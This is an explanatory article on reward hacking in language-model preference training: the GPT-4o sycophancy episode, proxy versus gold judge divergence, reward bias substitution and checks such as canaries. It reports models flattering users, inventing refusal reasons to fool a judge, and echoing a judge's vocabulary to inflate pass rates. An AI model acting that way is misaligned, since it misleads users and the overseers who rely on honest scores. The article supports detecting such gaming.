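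OpenAI learned how misleading approval can be when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, its automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions.

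User approval was part of both the reward and the evidence for release. The trial users had not supplied the training feedback, but they could easily share the same liking for agreement, so their approval was weak evidence that the reward had worked. A second LLM judge that makes the same mistakes as the first provides weak evidence for the same reason. The testers noticed something that neither the ratings nor the automatic tests measured, though they did not identify it as sycophancy.

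This is a single release in which OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account cannot establish how much the user feedback contributed. The case is also more about flattery than length, but a compliment at the start of an answer is filler by most definitions, and users seem to have approved of the more flattering model.

### Where a shorter answer is the wrong goal

Restricting the prompts is one way to avoid applying a concision term where it does not fit. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, which measures excess length only on prompts for which a brief answer is ideal. A score from such a benchmark is easier to interpret, but it does not cover open questions, where padding is harder to separate from detail.

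Most of the scores in use are poorly suited to teaching. A student who does not follow a definition may need the same idea again as an example, then as a picture in words. Ryu and colleagues' precision score removes sentences that repeat an earlier point, so it could count the second explanation as waste. A quick preference rating might not show whether the repetition helped, because a student can like a short explanation and still be unable to solve the next problem. Testing the student afterwards would be a better measure.

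Safety warnings are hard to score because some readers need them, but others are filler. Most readers of an answer about decongestants do not have high blood pressure, so average ratings might favour an answer without the warning about it, even though readers with the condition need that warning. A stock line about seeing a doctor, however, is often filler. A score therefore has to reflect whether the warning names a specific risk and what happens if a reader misses it, which a word count or a phrase list cannot measure.

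The right length for an answer depends partly on whether the user asks for detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the expected length is undefined for many requests, and proposes stating a limit in the prompt. A judge can then check whether the answer keeps to the limit. This removes much of the guesswork from an evaluation, although real users seldom give a word limit.

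Users also differ in how they feel about length, and averaging can hide this. Suppose half of a service's users choose the longer answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. The longer answer wins half of all comparisons, so a regression with a single length coefficient would put it at about zero, even though both groups have strong preferences about length.

In Scale AI's comparisons, 89% of users had a college degree and the median age was 31, so their votes may be a poor guide to how much explanation a child or someone reading in a second language needs. A developer with enough data could estimate a separate length coefficient for each group of readers, or let users set the level of detail and judge concision against that setting.

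## What a divergence shows and how to read one

After choosing a clean measure, a researcher can plot it beside the proxy reward and check whether the curves separate. They can separate for many reasons, some unrelated to the answers. The simplest is the choice of units.

### Why the size of the gap means little

Suppose a developer replaces the proxy r with ar + b, where a is positive. This changes its units and its zero point, but it ranks every answer as before. Between two checkpoints, the proxy gap then changes by

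$$\Delta G = a\,\Delta r_{\text{proxy}} - \Delta r_{\text{clean}}$$

Reporting the change from the starting model, as Wahi suggests, is useful partly because it cancels the offset b, but it does not cancel the factor a. If the proxy rises by 0.10 and the clean measure by 0.06, the gap grows by 0.04. If the proxy's units were twice as large, the proxy would rise by only 0.05 for the same answers, and the gap would shrink by 0.01.

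Dividing each score by its standard deviation over the starting model's answers puts the proxy reward and the clean measure on a common scale, but this scale is only a convention. If those answers get similar scores on the clean measure, its standard deviation is small, and later changes in it look large.

The two curves are better evidence than the gap between them, because the choice of units and offset affects the gap but not whether each curve rises or falls. Both curves should use the same prompts at every checkpoint. Annotators compare answers to one prompt at a time, so a reward model fitted to their choices can have a different offset for each prompt. If the prompts change between checkpoints, the average reward can change even when the policy has not.

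### What a biased judge can do to the curves

Yang and colleagues, who graded their training runs with a proxy judge and a stronger gold judge, interpret only the direction of the curves, not the size of the gap between them. If the gold judge scores every answer 0.1 too low, its curve shifts down by 0.1 but still rises when answers improve and falls when they get worse. Wahi points out that if a proxy's error is constant, picking its favourite from more and more answers cannot lower the expected true reward. A constant bias in either judge therefore cannot explain a gold curve that falls while the proxy curve rises.

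The argument fails when the bias differs between answers. Suppose the gold judge takes 0.2 off every answer with bullet points, whether or not they help the reader. If the share of answers with bullet points rises from 10% to 60%, the gold average falls by 0.10 even if quality stays the same. The penalty per answer hasn't changed, but the average error has grown because the policy uses bullet points more often. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A bias that raises scores can also hide a decline, as it did when policies learned to fool a gold judge with invented reasons for refusing.

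The size of the fall in the gold score helps show how plausible such a bias is. In the medical run without dropout, the late gold score averaged three points below its peak. A judge that marked down some style by 6 points would produce that fall if the style spread to an additional 50% of the answers. In the science run, the score fell by about 22 points, so the same spread would require a markdown of about 44 points. A stylistic bias could fairly easily explain the medical result but is unlikely to explain the science result.

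Yang and colleagues also compared the two judges criterion by criterion at step 600. In the science run, the proxy judge accepted 89.5% of criteria and the gold judge 46.0%. Criteria that only the proxy judge accepted made up 43.4% of the total, and criteria that only the gold judge accepted made up 0.1%. In the medical run, these shares were 41.5% and 2.5%. They conclude that the proxy judge gives too much credit. That is the more likely explanation, but a gold judge that was too strict with answers from late in training would produce the same pattern.

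The text of the answers is stronger evidence. Anyone who reads the late science answers can see the repeated headers and placeholder lists. For the medical run, people could grade a few dozen answers from steps 240 and 600 without knowing which step each answer came from.

### Six possible outcomes of a correction

A researcher who traces a divergence to one feature, such as length, will often correct the reward and test the corrected version on a fixed collection of responses, called an audit set. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that this kind of test cannot establish that the correction worked, even if the corrected reward no longer tracks length and still ranks the responses well.

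The paper classifies a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on how the true reward differs between them, and on whether an unwanted feature other than the targeted one has changed:

| True reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful fix | Success with a side effect |
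| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The proof uses a toy model that gives each response three features, which can stand for length, confidence and substance. People want only substance. The proxy is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the audit set, the three features are uncorrelated.

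Training then moves a starting model towards answers with a high reward, while a KL penalty of strength β holds it back. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, removing length from the reward changes the average of feature j by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\text{Corr}(\text{length}, j)}{\beta}$$

The correlation here is between length and substance across the starting model's own answers. If that model's longer answers tend to have more substance, the old reward for length indirectly encouraged substance, and the correction removes that encouragement.

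Now apply the same correction to four starting models, with β equal to 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with substance | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

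(In the paper's version, the correlation between length and confidence is positive, so confidence falls instead of rising. The argument works either way.)

The audit set, proxy, correction and true reward are the same in all four cases. Any statistic computed from the audit set is therefore the same too, including ranking accuracy, correlation with length and agreement with the true reward. The outcomes differ because the starting models differ, and the audit set contains no information about that difference. Checking that the trained policy writes shorter answers would not distinguish the cases either, since average length falls by one standard deviation in all four.

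Rankings also don't reflect changes of scale. If a correction halves every score, the ranking stays the same, but training with the same KL penalty behaves as if the penalty had doubled. Standard GRPO largely avoids this problem because it divides by the spread of scores within each group.

### What it takes to tell the outcomes apart

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that researchers can identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and every unwanted feature on responses from both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, the result is useful as a list of what to measure.

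The result about audit sets is less obvious, but it shows only that misleading cases exist, not how common they are. Audit scores are still somewhat informative. The paper cites two relevant studies. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, audit accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning. In a study by Ivison and colleagues, the reward model with the highest audit score (79.8) produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. Those policies differed by only 1.2 points on average, and each came from a single run, so this reversal could be due to chance.

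The proof also depends on the audit set differing from the starting model's answers. If the audit set is a sample of those answers and β is known, researchers can estimate what training will do by giving each answer a weight proportional to

$$e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with the weights for each prompt adding up to 1. Doing this once with the original reward and once with the corrected one predicts both policies. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

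A numerical example from Wahi shows how badly rare answers can matter. A model has five possible outputs:

| Output | Share of the starting model's answers | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

For 96% of the starting model's answers, the proxy is within 0.10 of the true reward, and the average gap is about −0.01. Picking whichever of eight answers the proxy scores highest raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68. With more answers to choose from, outputs d and e are picked more often, and the true reward falls towards 0.10 while the proxy approaches 1. An audit set of 200 answers from this model has a 37% chance of containing no example of e, and reweighting can't correct for an answer that isn't in the sample.

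A limit on KL divergence gives some protection. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, Wahi shows that

$$|G(\pi) - G(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{d/2}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and d is the KL divergence from it. When both scores run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2. At a divergence of 0.02, the gap can then change by at most 0.2. For the best of 16 answers, where the divergence can reach 1.84, the limit is 1.92. That says almost nothing, because the gap could never change by more than 2 anyway.

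### How well the assumptions hold

For open questions, a clean measure has to stand in for the true reward, and the choice of measure can change how a result is classified. The length-penalty experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* counts as harmful bias substitution if the measure is accuracy on open trivia questions, but as neutral substitution if it is accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

The classification also needs a list of unwanted features, and the policy can shift to one that isn't on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore recommends claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel". Partly useful features, such as length, are difficult to classify. The paper's definitions generally count them as wanted, so a shift towards one does not count as substitution even when it is harmful. Any change in an unwanted feature counts as a side effect, even a welcome one, so a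 length correction that also made a model less overconfident would not qualify as a clean success.

The features should also be able to vary separately, which is not always possible in real text. A short answer has less room for exclamation marks than a long one, so a count of exclamation marks partly measures length. Dividing the count by the number of words reduces this problem.

Finally, the classification uses averages. If a policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence may stay the same while its answers become more misleading. Plotting confidence separately for right and wrong answers would reveal this.

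### What 30 published corrections reported

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from retests in *Reward Bias Substitution* itself. Another twelve measured a trained policy or selected answers and found an improvement, but did not report how other unwanted features on a stated list had changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true reward on answers that were selected or came from a trained policy. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the resulting policy, although a length penalty rewards a policy for dropping hedges.

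The paper concludes that none of these works reported enough to establish a successful fix. Still, the twelve corrections with measured improvements may well have worked, and a developer who cares mainly about overall quality might reasonably accept a side effect.

Its advice to anyone proposing a correction is fairly concrete:

- Use the corrected reward for best-of-n selection or a short training run, and measure the answers that result.
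- Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, including those that the correction does not target.
- Report the standard deviation of the reward's scores before and after the correction.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models of different lineages.
- Estimate the true reward with a judge that does not share the reward's criteria.
- If the true reward does not rise, try weaker versions of the correction.

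The last step helps explain why a correction failed. If a weaker correction beats no correction, the original one was too strong. If every strength makes things worse, the correction is probably removing something useful. In the length-penalty experiment, accuracy on trivia questions was four points lower even with half the full penalty. This doesn't suggest that a milder penalty would have helped, but the experiment tried only two strengths.

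Following all of this takes a lot of compute. Two starting models, each trained with and without the correction on four random seeds, require 16 training runs. The paper's training experiment used one starting model. Best-of-n selection is a sensible first test because it needs no training, but it can miss exploits that the starting model almost never produces.

### A worked example with four checkpoints

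Suppose a researcher defines the clean measure as quality minus 0.5 times the share of filler, and records the following:

| Step | Proxy | Quality | Filler share | Clean measure | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.345 | 0.455 |

The gap doubles over the first 100 steps, but the answers improve. Quality rises by 0.08 and the filler share by 0.02, so the clean measure would fall only if the filler weight were above 4.

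Between steps 100 and 200, the clean measure falls by 0.04. With a filler weight of w instead of 0.5, the change would be

$$\Delta_{100 \to 200} = 0.01 - 0.10\,w$$

so the fall disappears if w is below 0.1. At w = 0.1, a reader would accept ten more percentage points of filler in return for one more point of quality. Someone who minds filler even less than that should prefer the model from step 200. Whether the answers got worse here is a value judgement, and more measurements of the policy would not settle it. Asking readers to choose between pairs of answers could at least show how much filler bothers them.

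For the last 100 steps, the change is

$$\Delta_{200 \to 300} = -0.07 - 0.13\,w$$

which is negative for any weight of zero or more. Quality fell and filler rose, so the answers got worse by both terms. However, it doesn't follow that training as a whole made the model worse. From step 0 to step 300, the change is 0.02 − 0.25w, so the final model is worse than the starting model only if w is above 0.08.

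A change between checkpoints may also be sampling error. *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests treating a change as real only if it exceeds a band based on its standard error. Suppose each checkpoint's quality score is an average over 500 answers, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% band for a difference between two checkpoints is then about ±0.037, so the quality gain of 0.01 between steps 100 and 200 could be anything from a loss of 0.027 to a gain of 0.047. If the gain were 0.047, the clean measure would still fall slightly at the researcher's chosen w of 0.5, but not at any w below 0.47. The quality loss of 0.07 in the last 100 steps is well outside the band.

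Tracking more features makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent features and a 95% band for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. *Reward Bias Substitution* accepts this risk to avoid missing a substitution. A second run with a different seed would rule out many false alarms.

The filler detector may also be wrong. If half of the extra filler at step 200 is useful warnings that the detector misjudged, filler rose by 5 points instead of 10, and the threshold for w moves from 0.1 to 0.2. The loss after step 200 doesn't depend on the detector, because quality itself fell, but it does depend on the quality grader. The researcher should therefore have people compare some answers from steps 200 and 300.

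Filler and the proxy score could have risen for separate reasons, so these numbers don't establish that the proxy rewards filler. The researcher can test this by deleting the filler from a sample of step-300 answers, leaving the rest unchanged, and scoring them again with the proxy. If the scores drop well below 0.80, the filler was raising them.

### Matching each pattern to a check

A clean measure can stay flat while a system heavily exploits the proxy. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. In another incident, corrupted labels led the system to remove correct compliance rules from its prompt. Performance can therefore fall because the feedback is wrong, even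 when the system has found no shortcut.

New prompts and new judges catch different problems. If the policy has memorized the evaluation questions, new prompts will expose this even with the old judge. If it has learned a phrase that raises the old judge's scores, the phrase will probably raise scores on new prompts too, and only a judge without that bias will expose the problem.

When the curves do not diverge, Wahi suggests including a few canaries, which are test items with a deliberately wrong reference answer. A policy that solves the items properly should fail them. If it passes one, it may have had access to the hidden answers or exploited a fault in the scoring. A pass can also be a coincidence, so it is a reason to investigate but does not prove cheating. Canary results should be left out of the average score because a correct answer to a canary is marked as a failure.

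The table assumes that the proxy is rising, except in the last row, where it may also be flat:

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise, and the gap widens | Answers are improving more slowly than the proxy suggests; the two scores use different units; the clean measure shares some of the proxy's bias | Plot the curves separately, then have people compare early and late answers without knowing which are which |
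| Clean measure stays flat | The policy has found a shortcut that does little harm; the clean measure cannot detect the change; gains in one term cancel losses in another | Plot each term, and test whether the clean measure notices answers that someone has deliberately improved or damaged |
| Clean measure falls | Answers are getting worse; the clean judge dislikes a new style; the training labels are wrong; the fall is due to chance | Rewrite late answers in the earlier style without changing their content and grade them again; inspect the labels; repeat the run with another seed |
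| Only one term falls | The policy is trading one goal for another; the detector for that term is making mistakes | Read the passages that lowered the term, and calculate the weights at which the total would still rise |
| Scores are missing | The judge has a technical fault; the policy has learned to write answers that the judge cannot score | Compare the missing share with the starting model's, calculate the lowest and highest possible averages, and read a sample of unscored answers |
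| No divergence | There is no hacking; both scores reward the same shortcut; the exploit was there from the start; training has not yet reached the flaw | Add canaries, use a different kind of measure, inspect the starting model's answers, and test again after more training or with a larger n |
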